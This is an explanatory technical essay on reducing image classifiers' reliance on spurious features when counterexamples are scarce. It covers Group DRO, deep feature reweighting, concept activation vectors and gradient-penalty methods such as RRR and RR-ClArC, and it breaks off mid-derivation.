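# Regularisation against spurious features when counterexamples are scarce

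## Why a few counterexamples do not stop a classifier from using a spurious feature

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but does not determine it, so it may not predict the label in other data. A core feature determines the label and continues to predict it when the data change. Classifiers often rely on spurious features, which researchers call shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays.

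The usual remedies need labelled examples in which the spurious feature does not predict the correct label. Where such examples are scarce, an alternative is regularisation, which here means adding a term to the training objective that penalises reliance on a suspected feature. The argument for it is that a large network can fit all the counterexamples, when there are only a handful, and still use the feature.

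### Tissue images from two hospitals

Suppose one hospital mostly carries out preventive examinations and another specialises in treating breast cancer. Someone trains a neural network on their pooled microscope images to separate healthy tissue from tissue with metastases. Images from the first hospital have a pink cast and images from the second are more purple, because the two laboratories work under different conditions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built this case from Camelyon17, a collection of histopathology images. In one version of their data, 98% of the healthy images come from the first hospital and 98% of the cancer images come from the second. The colour cast is the spurious feature, and the visible signs of cancer are the core feature.

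Each image has a class label (healthy or cancerous) and an attribute label (pink or purple), and the two labels together define its group. The 800 training images fall into four groups: 392 healthy and pink, 392 cancerous and purple, 8 healthy and purple, and 8 cancerous and pink. The last two groups are the minority groups, and their 16 images are the counterexamples, in which colour points to the wrong class.

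A rule that looks only at colour classifies 98% of such data correctly, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide here. The same rule scores 50% on average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the accuracies in the four groups, and 0% on worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst.

Standard training minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. The colour rule is nearly perfect by that measure. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that there is a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, so using the feature can improve performance on data that resemble the training data.

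Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image network, from random initial weights on the 800 tissue images. It reached 100% training accuracy in every group, including the counterexamples, but its worst-group accuracy on balanced test data was 9.2%. The ordinary validation score was 99%, so it did not reveal the problem. The validation set held 200 images, with only two in each minority group, and the group accuracies imply that the network's only two errors were both images in one of those groups.

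The clearest example is a synthetic dataset that Delzer and Bender call Squares. Each image shows a small red square on a grey background. The brightness of the square determines the class, and the brightness of the background agrees with the class in 98% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 100% on the training images and 1.8% on the test images. Because two numbers describe each image, they could plot the learned boundary between the classes. It ran almost at right angles to the correct one and separated bright backgrounds from dark ones, almost regardless of the square's brightness.

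The table gives the results for all nine uncorrected networks. "Symmetric" data have two minority groups of 8 training images each. In "asymmetric" data, the spurious feature splits one class evenly, and only the other class has a minority group of 8. The follicle images are naturally imbalanced, and their smallest group has 93 training images.

| Data | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test | Average group accuracy, test |
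|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | background brightness | 100.0% | 1.8% | 51.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | background brightness | 100.0% | 12.0% | 68.1% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | opacity of a watermark | 12.5% | 7.3% | 51.3% |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | opacity of a watermark | 100.0% | 1.0% | 59.4% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | gender | 100.0% | 38.2% | 72.7% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | gender | 100.0% | 40.6% | 76.2% |
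| Tissue, symmetric | colour cast | 100.0% | 9.2% | 55.3% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | colour cast | 100.0% | 42.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | follicle size | 49.4% | 48.1% | 72.5% |

Seven of the nine networks fitted every counterexample, but the network for smiling faces on symmetric data got only one of eight right in its worst group and did about as badly on new images. Gender did less damage than background brightness or the watermark, perhaps because a network has to combine many cues to infer it. These are single training runs, so differences of a few points between rows mean little, but a gap as large as the one between 100% and 1.8% is meaningful.

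### Fitting counterexamples by memorising them

A network memorises a training example when it classifies that example correctly using details that do not help it classify others, such as the noise in one photograph. A network could also fit all the training data using the core feature, so we need to explain why large networks so often combine the spurious feature with memorisation instead.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of network size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender predicts hair colour. Their narrowest network had a worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group, of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. Wider networks reduced the training error to zero, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. The training objective already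 gave every group the same total weight, so underweighting of the minority groups cannot explain the result.

Their explanation turns on how many exceptions each rule leaves. They analysed a linear model whose input consists of one core number, one spurious number and N numbers of pure noise. When N is far larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. Weight placed along one example's noise vector then changes the prediction for that example and hardly any other, which is memorisation in its plainest form. Every memorised example adds to the length of the weight vector, and training of this kind converges to the shortest weight vector that separates the classes with a fixed margin. Write n for the number of training examples, n_min for the number of counterexamples, σ² for the typical squared length of a noise vector and γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ for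 positive constants. Then:

- some model that uses the spurious feature and not the core feature has squared length of at most γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min / σ²;
- every model that uses the core feature and not the spurious feature has squared length of at least γ₃ · n / σ².

The second bound grows with the whole training set because the core feature in this model is noisy. It gives the wrong label for a fixed share of all examples, and a classifier that relies on it has to memorise those examples. When counterexamples are few, relying on the spurious feature gives the shorter vector.

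The argument also applies loosely to the tissue images. The colour rule leaves 16 exceptions, so a rule based on the tissue itself improves on the colour rule only if it leaves fewer than about 16 exceptions among 800 images, an error rate under 2%. That is hard to achieve for a network learning to recognise metastases from 800 small pictures.

The formal theorem covers a more extreme case, in which at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples belong to the majority groups. In that case, the worst-group error is at least two thirds once the model has enough noise features, while a model without them can stay below one quarter. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 90% of examples in the majority groups. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at around 55%. This increase disappeared when the groups were equal in size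 or when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, which is good evidence that the imbalance and the feature together cause it.

### Features that fit eight examples by luck

Having few examples also makes irrelevant features look informative by accident, whatever the size of the network. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a class with n examples and a binary feature that is unrelated to the class and present in each example with probability one half. All n examples have the feature with probability (1/2)^n, and all lack it with the same probability, so the feature takes a single value across the class with probability 2 × (1/2)^n = 2^(1−n).

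The probability that eight fair coin flips all land the same way is 1 in 128. A ResNet-18 passes 512 numbers to its last layer. If these behaved like independent coin flips, about four of them would take the same value across all eight examples by chance, and the probability of at least one doing so would be about 98%. Real activations are neither binary nor independent, so this shows only the scale of the problem. With sixteen examples, the expected number drops from four to 1/64.

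Hackstein and Bender count the examples of a rare class, but the same calculation applies to the eight healthy purple images. They also point out that the argument is limited because examples from the larger class can expose a chance feature. A feature shared by all eight healthy purple images would also appear in about half of the 392 cancerous purple ones, so it could not isolate the eight by itself. Four such features together would still match about 25 of the 392. A network that adds a few more chance features has a rule that fits the training data but does not hold outside it.

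Spurious features also arise by accident in real data. In Delzer and Bender's tissue data, a black bar covers part of a few images from the pink hospital. The training and validation data included only ten cancer images from that hospital, and none had the bar, so the bar predicted healthy tissue.

### Two remedies that depend on counterexamples

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, changes what training minimises. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss over all examples with the average loss in the worst group:

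minimise over the network's weights: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises a group's weight according to that group's current loss, rescales the weights so they add up to one, and updates the network in proportion to the weight of the example's group. In the tissue case, the sixteen counterexamples would dominate training as long as the network got them wrong.

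Once a network has memorised every training example, its loss is close to zero in all groups, so Group DRO has no worst group left to improve. With ordinary settings, Group DRO had the same worst-group test accuracy as standard training on CelebA, 41.1%, and raised it only from 65.7% to 66.4% on a language task. It helped noticeably only on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9%. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, and Group DRO then reached 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. Standard training with the same weight decay reached only 37.8% and 21.3%, so these results required both Group DRO and strong weight decay.

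Group size still matters after that fix, because the network can only generalise from the counterexamples it has. On Waterbirds with strong weight decay, the smallest group lost 15.4 points of accuracy between training and testing, and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant that the user tunes. For the tissue images, this correction would be seven times as large for a group of 8 as for a group of 392. It gives the small group more weight in training, but it cannot add information about what healthy purple tissue looks like in general. The smallest groups in their three datasets held 56, 1,387 and 1,521 examples, so even the smallest of these had seven times as many counterexamples as the tissue group of 8.

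Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on the observation that a network may learn the core feature without using it much. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples at all. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned features that identify the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. DFR therefore replaces only the last layer, training a new one on a small set in which all groups are the same size. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

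The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, because every other group must be cut to match it. With eight examples in each of four groups, the set has 32 images. The new layer can separate the classes in many ways when it has only 32 points in a space of 512 activations, and most of those ways don't work on other images. Kirichenko and colleagues got better results with images that the network had not trained on, but when a group has only eight examples, setting some aside leaves fewer for everything else. Delzer and Bender reused training images for this reason. They also adjusted the existing last layer, whereas the original method trains a new one. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was negligible and the layer barely changed. A new layer would start with a substantial loss, but it would still use activations that the network learned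 while memorising the same images.

DFR also assumes that the network has already learned the core feature. Its best results came from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a very large general image collection. Without pretraining, worst-group accuracy after DFR was 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images, but 85.0% on CelebA, which has 162,770. A network trained from random initial weights on 800 images is much closer to the Waterbirds case.

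### Adding a penalty for reliance

Group DRO and DFR both leave it to the counterexamples to show which feature is at fault. When there are eight per group, a person often knows more than the data do. A pathologist can say that the colour cast comes from the laboratory and has no bearing on the diagnosis. Training can use that knowledge through a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × R

Here R measures how much the network relies on the suspected feature, and λ, the penalty strength, sets how much R counts against the ordinary loss. With λ = 0, this is standard training. As λ grows, training further reduces the network's reliance on colour, even where colour helps it classify the training images.

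The penalty can still influence training after the network has memorised the counterexamples, when the other remedies lose their effect. A memorised counterexample adds almost nothing to the ordinary loss, but R can stay large as long as the output depends on colour, and training can compute it on the 784 majority images as well as on the sixteen exceptions. However, someone has to name the right feature, because penalising a core feature would suppress what the network should use. Computing R also requires locating colour inside the network. Most methods look for it as a direction in the activations, the vector of numbers that a chosen layer computes for each image, and estimating that direction requires its own labelled examples.

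## Estimating the spurious direction from labelled examples

Penalising reliance on colour in the tissue images requires knowing how the network's activations change when the same tissue appears in purple instead of pink. The usual estimate of this change is a concept activation vector (CAV), a list of numbers with one entry per activation. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to measure how strongly a concept such as stripes influences a prediction such as "zebra". Some methods of computing a CAV give a vector that detects the feature well but points in the wrong direction for a penalty.

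### From images to activations and labels

The procedure starts by splitting the trained network at a chosen layer. The part up to that layer turns an image x into a vector of activations a(x), and the rest turns a(x) into class scores. The procedure then runs a set of images through the first part, records their activations, and gives each image an attribute label t, such as 1 for purple and 0 for pink. Finally, it calculates the CAV, written h, from the pairs of a(x) and t. Swapping the labels only reverses the direction of h.

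The choice of layer matters because networks represent different features at different depths. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) notes that simple features such as colours and edges appear in early layers, and more abstract ones, such as a sticking plaster on skin, appear nearer the output. That suggests using an early layer for a colour cast and a later one for gender, but in practice researchers often use a late layer for everything. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) uses the last convolutional layer even for overall image brightness, because it probably separates features best, but calls the best choice an open question. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) cites earlier work showing that CAVs for the same concept are inconsistent across layers, so a direction found at one layer is not a reliable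 guide to another. The earlier work also found that CAVs vary with the set of example images and the concept's position in the image.

A convolutional layer outputs one number per channel at every position of a grid. For an image of standard size, the last such layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, or 25,088 numbers. Dreyer and colleagues kept only the largest value in each channel, a step called max-pooling, which would leave 512 numbers here. Pooling discards position, so a timestamp in the left corner and one in the right corner produce similar activations. Averaging each channel over the grid instead should suit a colour cast, which affects every position, but would dilute a timestamp that covers two of the 49 positions. Delzer and Bender treated the choice between max-pooling and averaging as a setting to tune.

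### Two formulas for the vector

The original method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute label from the activations and uses its weights as the CAV:

minimise over h and b: average of loss(tᵢ, h · a(xᵢ) + b) + γ × (size of h)

Here b is a constant offset and γ controls a penalty on large weights. Ridge and lasso regression use the squared error as the loss, and logistic regression uses the negative log-probability of the correct label. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. In every case, h is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary between purple and pink images.

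The second method needs no classifier. Dreyer and colleagues call its result a signal CAV, and Pahde and colleagues call it a pattern CAV:

h = Σᵢ (a(xᵢ) − ā)(tᵢ − t̄)

where ā is the mean activation vector and t̄ the mean attribute label. Up to a constant factor, each entry of h is the covariance between one activation and the attribute label.

Suppose the attribute has two values, with n₁ purple images and n₂ pink ones, n in total, and mean activations ā₁ and ā₂. The covariance is then (n₁n₂/n²)(ā₁ − ā₂), and the variance of the attribute label is n₁n₂/n². Pahde and colleagues divide the covariance by the variance, so the signal CAV is ā₁ − ā₂. It points from the average pink image to the average purple one and has no settings to tune.

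### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

A linear classifier's weights have to respond to colour and also cancel out anything else that makes purple and pink images hard to tell apart. Pahde and colleagues take this explanation from research on brain imaging and call these other influences distractors.

Suppose a network has only two activations, and changing the colour from pink to purple raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The true colour direction is then (1, 0). If the thickness of the tissue slice is unrelated to colour but moves both activations together, subtracting the second activation from the first removes most of the variation due to thickness and makes the colour easier to detect. The best weights for telling the colours apart therefore include a negative weight on the second activation, even though colour has no effect on it.

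Pahde and colleagues derive the size of this effect. If the distractor has variance 1 along the direction (sin τ, cos τ) and each activation has independent noise of variance σ², the least noisy weights are proportional to (1, w₂), where

w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

For the thickness example, τ is 45°. With σ² = 0.1, w₂ is −0.5/0.6, or about −0.83. If the noise is Gaussian and both colours are equally common, these weights identify the colour correctly in 88% of images, compared with 74% for (1, 0), but they point 40° away from the true direction. The difference of means avoids this error because thickness averages out over enough images of each colour.

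Differences in scale cause a similar error. If an activation's values are a thousand times larger, the true shift in that activation is also a thousand times larger, but logistic regression gives it a weight a thousand times smaller, because that is enough to have the same effect on the prediction. Putting all activations on the same scale first reduces the error. In the experiments by Pahde and colleagues, this improved the vectors from linear classifiers, but the pattern CAV was still more accurate.

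### Comparing each vector with the true shift

Normally nobody knows the true direction, but it is possible to measure it for a feature that one can add to an image. Dreyer and colleagues used three such features, which they inserted into one class of each training set:

- a timestamp on ImageNet photographs;
- extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands;
- a hidden message in the least significant bits of the pixels in pictures of skin lesions, which is almost invisible to people.

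They trained networks on these data and computed CAVs from the labelled images. Then they ran each test image through the network with and without the feature and recorded the change in activations, Δa(x). The score was the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the average change, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

overall alignment = cosine(h, mean of Δa(x) over all images)

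For VGG-16, an older and larger image network, signal CAVs scored over 0.9, which means they were less than 26° from the true direction. Vectors from SVM, ridge, lasso and logistic regression all scored under 0.6, which is more than 53° away. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 showed a similar pattern.

The test favours the signal CAV, because the CAV and the target are both differences between averages. The target is still the right one, since the penalty is meant to stop the output from changing when the feature is added. Pahde and colleagues found the same ranking at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 on three datasets, including one of synthetic birds. The SVM was better at detecting the feature in images, so detection accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing a CAV.

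Heatmaps are not a reliable check either. Dreyer and colleagues used them to show which parts of each image contributed most to a CAV's response. For the three inserted features, the heatmaps for the ridge and SVM vectors highlighted the feature about as well as those for the signal CAV, even though the ridge and SVM vectors had much lower alignment.

Comparing the CAV with the change in each image separately and averaging the cosines gave lower alignment. Some of the lowest scores came from images that the insertion barely altered, such as those with a black timestamp on a dark background. A single vector describes a feature's average effect, which can differ considerably from its effect on one image.

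### Taking both sets of examples from one class

The difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between purple and pink images. In the tissue data, the largest such difference apart from colour is the diagnosis. Suppose that purple shifts the activations by d and cancer shifts them by c. Of the 400 purple images, 98% show cancer, compared with 2% of the 400 pink ones. If one compares all purple images with all pink ones, the expected difference is

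d + (0.98 − 0.02) c = d + 0.96 c

This vector contains almost as much of the core feature as of the spurious one, so penalising it would discourage the network from recognising cancer. Collecting more images with the same imbalance does not help. Kim's original method, which compares examples of a concept with random images, has the same flaw if the random images come from this training set, because purple images differ from a random sample by 0.5d + 0.48c, which is the same direction.

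Taking both sets of images from one class fixes this problem. If both sets contain only healthy images, cancer is absent from both, so c drops out and only d remains. Dreyer and colleagues computed all their CAVs within the class that contained the artifact, and Delzer and Bender also followed this rule.

Delzer and Bender also require both sets to represent the class well. If the healthy purple images mostly came from older patients, for example, the vector would also contain the effect of age on healthy tissue.

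### How many examples the direction needs

Using only one class removes the core feature, but it can leave very few examples. Only 8 of the 400 healthy images are purple. The error from such a small sample is easy to estimate if the noise is isotropic, meaning every activation varies independently with the same variance σ².

Let p be the number of activations. The mean of n₁ noisy vectors has an expected squared error of pσ²/n₁, and the mean of n₂ vectors has pσ²/n₂. The two errors add up in the difference of means. When p is large, a random error is almost perpendicular to the true direction d, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the estimated vector. The expected cosine between the estimate and the true direction is therefore about

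|d| / √(|d|² + pσ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The table is an illustration that assumes p = 512, σ = 1 and |d| = 5. These values do not come from a trained network.

| Images of the rarer colour | Images of the other colour | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 392 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 350 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.91 |

The size of the smaller set determines the accuracy. Adding nearly 100,000 pink images makes no visible difference, whereas having about 110 purple images instead of 8 would raise the cosine to 0.9. The cosine also depends on how strongly the feature affects the activations. If |d| were 10, the first figure would be 0.78. Real activations are correlated and vary by different amounts, so the formula only roughly estimates how many examples are enough.

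Wenkmann and Garreau prove part of this result without assuming isotropic noise. For a fixed set of concept examples and N random comparison examples, they show that the total variance of the difference of means is tr(Σ)/N, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the activations. With isotropic noise, this is pσ²/N. They also prove that the variance falls in proportion to 1/N for logistic regression and the hinge loss, under some technical conditions. Their experiments on images, text and tables show roughly the same decline. For correcting biased networks, they recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as is practical.

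That advice addresses only one of the two sources of error. The theorem holds the concept examples fixed, so it covers only how much the vector changes when new comparison images are drawn. With eight purple images and a huge number of pink ones, the vector would hardly change between draws, but it would still reflect the peculiarities of those eight images.

With so few examples, it is better to compute the difference between purple and pink images separately for healthy and cancerous tissue, and average the two vectors, than to ignore the same-class rule. If colour shifts both classes in the same way, averaging raises the cosine with the colour direction from 0.53 to about 0.66 without bringing in the core feature. Comparing all 400 purple images with all 400 pink ones does bring it in. If c is as long as d and perpendicular to it, that comparison gives a cosine of about 0.70 with the colour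 direction, but also about 0.67 with the cancer direction. The error in the same-class estimate is random, so it has no tendency to point towards cancer.

### Attribute labels can be plentiful when counterexamples are not

In the symmetric tissue data, the images of each class's rarer colour are the counterexamples, so the same shortage limits the CAV and the other remedies. The shortage limits the CAV less when one class contains many images of both colours. Suppose 200 healthy images are pink, 200 are purple, and all 400 cancerous images are purple. The network then has no examples of pink cancerous tissue, but the healthy images alone give an expected cosine of 0.91 in the illustration.

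In the skin-lesion data that Dreyer and colleagues used for VGG-16, 8% of the melanoma images contained an inserted hidden message and no images of other lesions did. The group of other lesions with the message was therefore empty, so Group DRO could not have measured its loss and DFR could not have built a balanced set. Computing the CAV required only melanoma images with and without the message.

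Delzer and Bender point out that at least one class must include examples with both attribute values. If every healthy image were pink and every cancerous image purple, any comparison between colours would also compare diagnoses, so it would be impossible to separate d from c using the labelled images.

Attribute labels are often much easier to get than counterexamples. The hospital's records show which laboratory prepared each slide, so labelling hundreds of images by colour takes no medical expertise. A pink cancerous image can only come from a patient with cancer at the hospital that mostly does preventive examinations. Only a representative subset of the images needs labels. Where no records exist, someone can label images by eye or use clustering to propose labels.

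Attribute labels are unnecessary if the feature can be edited into an image. Averaging Δa(x) over edited images gives the direction with less noise, because the same tissue appears in both versions of each image. But anyone who can convincingly recolour healthy pink tissue can also recolour cancerous tissue, and so produce the missing counterexamples. A CAV from labelled images is therefore most useful for features that are easy to recognise but hard to edit.

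Estimating the direction in one class also assumes that it applies to the other. The purple cast might affect the activations differently in dense tumour tissue than in healthy tissue. Checking this requires cancerous images in both colours, so the check is unreliable with only eight pink ones and impossible with none.

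## Penalising the output's gradient along the direction

Once a vector h describes how the purple cast shifts the activations, the slope of the network's output along h can measure how much the network relies on colour. A steep slope means that a small step along h changes the cancer score a lot. The slope comes from the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each activation, and training software computes gradients anyway. The first method of this kind penalised gradients with respect to pixels, so it works only for features that someone can outline in the image.

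### Penalising gradients inside a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed marking the irrelevant parts of each input and penalising the output's gradient there. Later papers call the method RRR. A mask A contains a 1 for every pixel that should not matter and a 0 for every other pixel. Training minimises

ordinary loss + λ × Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)²

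plus the usual penalty on large weights. Here x_nd is pixel d of image n, and p_nk is the predicted probability of class k for that image. Ross and colleagues could instead have rewarded large gradients at the relevant pixels. They decided against it because even a relevant pixel should have little effect on an image far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large its gradient should be.

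They tested RRR on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit exactly, so there were no counterexamples. In the test images, the shade was random. A small network with standard training scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% when the same network learned from digits without squares. Masking the squares and penalising the gradients inside them restored the accuracy to that level.

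In a second test, tiny coloured images could be classified perfectly by either of two rules, one based on the corner pixels and the other on the top row. The network learned the corner rule every time. When Ross and colleagues penalised the gradients at the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. This required masks for about 1,000 images, or for only 50 if every training batch included some of those images. A gradient penalty can therefore determine which rule a network learns when both fit the training data equally well. However, the intended rule was fairly easy to learn in both tests, and recognising metastases is harder to learn.

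### Features that a mask cannot isolate

The colour cast in the tissue images affects every pixel, so a mask for it has to cover the whole image. The penalty therefore discourages the network from responding to anything in the image, including the tumour. Small gradients everywhere can improve generalisation a little, as Ross and colleagues note, but they do not make the network rely on tissue rather than colour. When Dreyer and colleagues applied RRR with a full mask to X-rays with added brightness, a VGG-16 was 49.8% accurate on brightened images, the same as without the penalty.

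Even a feature with clear edges can overlap with something that matters, such as a ruler lying across a skin lesion. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, used RRR only for artifacts they could localise, but used methods based on concept activation vectors for all artifacts.

The same limit applies outside images. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) considers software that grades spoken English and may rely on the number of words or the speaking rate. Both can be computed from a recording, but a network that receives only the recording does not take them as inputs, so there is no gradient with respect to them. In such cases, the penalty can instead apply to the gradient along a direction in the activations.

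### A slope of zero at every training image

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, raise a different objection, which also applies to penalties on activations. A gradient describes how the output behaves only very near an example. Suppose t measures colour, with t = 0 for pink and t = 1 for purple, and the network's output includes the term 3t² − 2t³. This term is 0 for pink images and 1 for purple ones, so the output depends on colour. Its slope, 6t − 6t², is zero at both t = 0 and t = 1. If every training image is either fully pink or fully purple, the gradient penalty is zero and does nothing to remove the term.

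Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian process regression, a method that puts a probability distribution over smooth functions. They require the slope along the spurious feature to be zero at every training point. The fitted function still changes with that feature, and the lower bound on that change shrinks only if the function becomes smoother in every direction. This extra smoothness also limits how sharply the function can respond to the core feature. They saw the same effect in a small network with two inputs. Its decision boundary had the right slope at every training point but curved in between, and it straightened only under a strong penalty on large weights.

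Their alternative is to change the masked pixels by a substantial amount and train the network to give the right answer anyway:

ordinary loss + α × max over ε of loss(f(x + ε ⊙ A), y)

Here ε is a change of at most κ in each pixel, ε ⊙ A restricts it to the masked pixels, and α sets how much this term counts. Finding the worst possible change exactly is too hard, so they tried three approximations:

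- averaging the loss over random noise;
- searching for a harmful change by gradient steps;
- computing guaranteed bounds on the output, which works only for small networks.

The table gives worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs. The digit task is a harder version of the one above, with a decoy that fills half the image. For the digits and the plants, each class is a group. The skin-lesion groups also depend on whether the image shows a coloured patch.

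| Training method | Digits with decoy | Diseased plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search for a harmful change | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Guaranteed bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty together | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Random noise does poorly on the digits because the decoy consists of many pixels that all reveal the label. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with D decoy inputs and one core input whose noise has variance 1/K. Training with random noise gives the core input a weight of K/(D + K) and divides the remaining D/(D + K) among the decoys. With K = 10, the core input's weight is 0.91 with one decoy but only 0.09 with a hundred, because independent noise on a hundred inputs mostly averages out.

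Combining two methods may have helped so much on the digits because the gradient penalty made the network less sensitive to the decoy but also to the digit, while training with guaranteed bounds preserved the response to the digit but left some response to the decoy. All these methods need masks, so they have the same difficulty with a colour cast as RRR.

### Moving the penalty to the activations

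Dreyer and colleagues replaced the mask with a direction. Their method, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), corrects a network that has already learned the shortcut. After estimating h, it freezes the first part of the network, which computes the activations a(x), and trains the second part, f, for a few more epochs, or passes through the data, to minimise

ordinary loss + λ × (∇ₐf(a(x)) · h)²

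The expression in brackets is the slope of the output along h, so the penalty is zero when a small step along h leaves the output unchanged. Squaring the slope penalises positive and negative slopes alike. The penalty itself uses neither class labels nor attribute labels.

The layers in the first part must stay frozen because h describes colour only in the activations they currently compute. If they could change, training could reduce the penalty by encoding colour in a different direction that the output could still use. Delzer and Bender give the same reason for freezing the early layers when a method removes a direction instead of penalising it. But as with deep feature reweighting, the frozen layers cannot learn new core features. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that one could unfreeze the whole network afterwards and continue training on clean data, if any exist.

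Dreyer and colleagues applied the penalty at the last convolutional layer. In a ResNet-18, little more than averaging and one linear layer comes after that point. RR-ClArC therefore adjusts essentially the same layer as deep feature reweighting, but it gets its information about colour from h instead of a balanced set of images. The objection about local slopes also mostly does not apply, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. In VGG-16, the objection still applies because three layers with nonlinear steps between them follow the last convolutional layer.

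### Several classes and random signs

A classifier has one score per class, and the penalty needs a single number to differentiate. RR-ClArC uses a weighted sum of the scores, with a vector m that contains one weight per class:

R = (∇ₐ[m · f(a(x))] · h)²

If every weight is set to 1, the penalty can be zero even when colour has a strong effect on the prediction. Suppose a step along h raises the cancer score by 2 and lowers the healthy score by 2. The sum of the scores does not change, so the penalty is zero.

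Dreyer and colleagues avoid this by drawing each weight at random from −1 and 1 for every image. If m_c is the weight for class c and g_c is the slope of that class's score along h, the penalty is (Σ m_c g_c)². Because the signs are independent, the products of different classes average to zero, so the expected penalty is Σ g_c². This is 8 in the example and reaches zero only when no score responds to h. Each image needs only one gradient computation, whatever the number of classes. In their tests on VGG-16, random signs worked slightly better than weights of 1.

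Delzer and Bender also compared other forms of the penalty. Using the absolute value of the slope, or the cosine of the angle between the gradient and h, gave no clear advantage over squaring the slope. The cosine ignores the size of the gradient, so a network can reduce the penalty by becoming more sensitive to other features while remaining just as sensitive to colour. Replacing the class scores with log-probabilities, as in RRR, worked well for the X-rays but did not remove the reliance on timestamps in ImageNet photographs. They treat the choice of variant as another setting to tune.

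RR-ClArC increased the training time of VGG-16 by about 20% on average, ranging from 2% to 67% depending on the dataset. RRR increased it by about 73%, because it has to compute gradients all the way back to the pixels, whereas RR-ClArC stops at the chosen layer. The difference was much larger for EfficientNet-B0, where RRR took up to 13 times as long as ordinary training and RR-ClArC took at most about one and a half times as long.

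Adding noise can also penalise the same slope. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, add random noise along suspected axes of a network's internal representation, penalise the resulting change in the output, and train the classifier to predict the right class despite the noise. They prove that for small noise this amounts to a gradient penalty concentrated on those axes, plus a term for the output's curvature. If the noise has standard deviation α and lies only along h, the average squared change in the scores is approximately α² Σ g_c², which is the expected RR-ClArC penalty with λ = α². Larger noise would also test the output further from each image, so it could detect a term such as 3t² − 2t³ that is flat at the training points.

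### The penalty in a model with two weights

A linear model shows exactly what the penalty does to the weights. Let the class y be 1 or −1, and let the spurious feature s equal y in 98% of cases. The model receives a noisy version of each:

- x₁ = y + noise of variance 1;
- x₂ = s + noise of variance 0.25.

The spurious input is the cleaner of the two, as colour is easier to read than tissue. The model computes w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the class from the sign. Its gradient is the weight vector w for every example, so training with squared loss minimises

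average of (w · x − y)² + λ (h · w)²

Let Σ now stand for the second-moment matrix, whose entries are the averages of xᵢxⱼ, and let c contain the averages of x₁y and x₂y. Without a penalty, the best weights are w₀ = Σ⁻¹c. With one, setting the derivative to zero gives Σw + λ(h · w)h = c, and therefore

w = w₀ − λ (h · w) Σ⁻¹h

Multiplying both sides by h and solving for h · w gives

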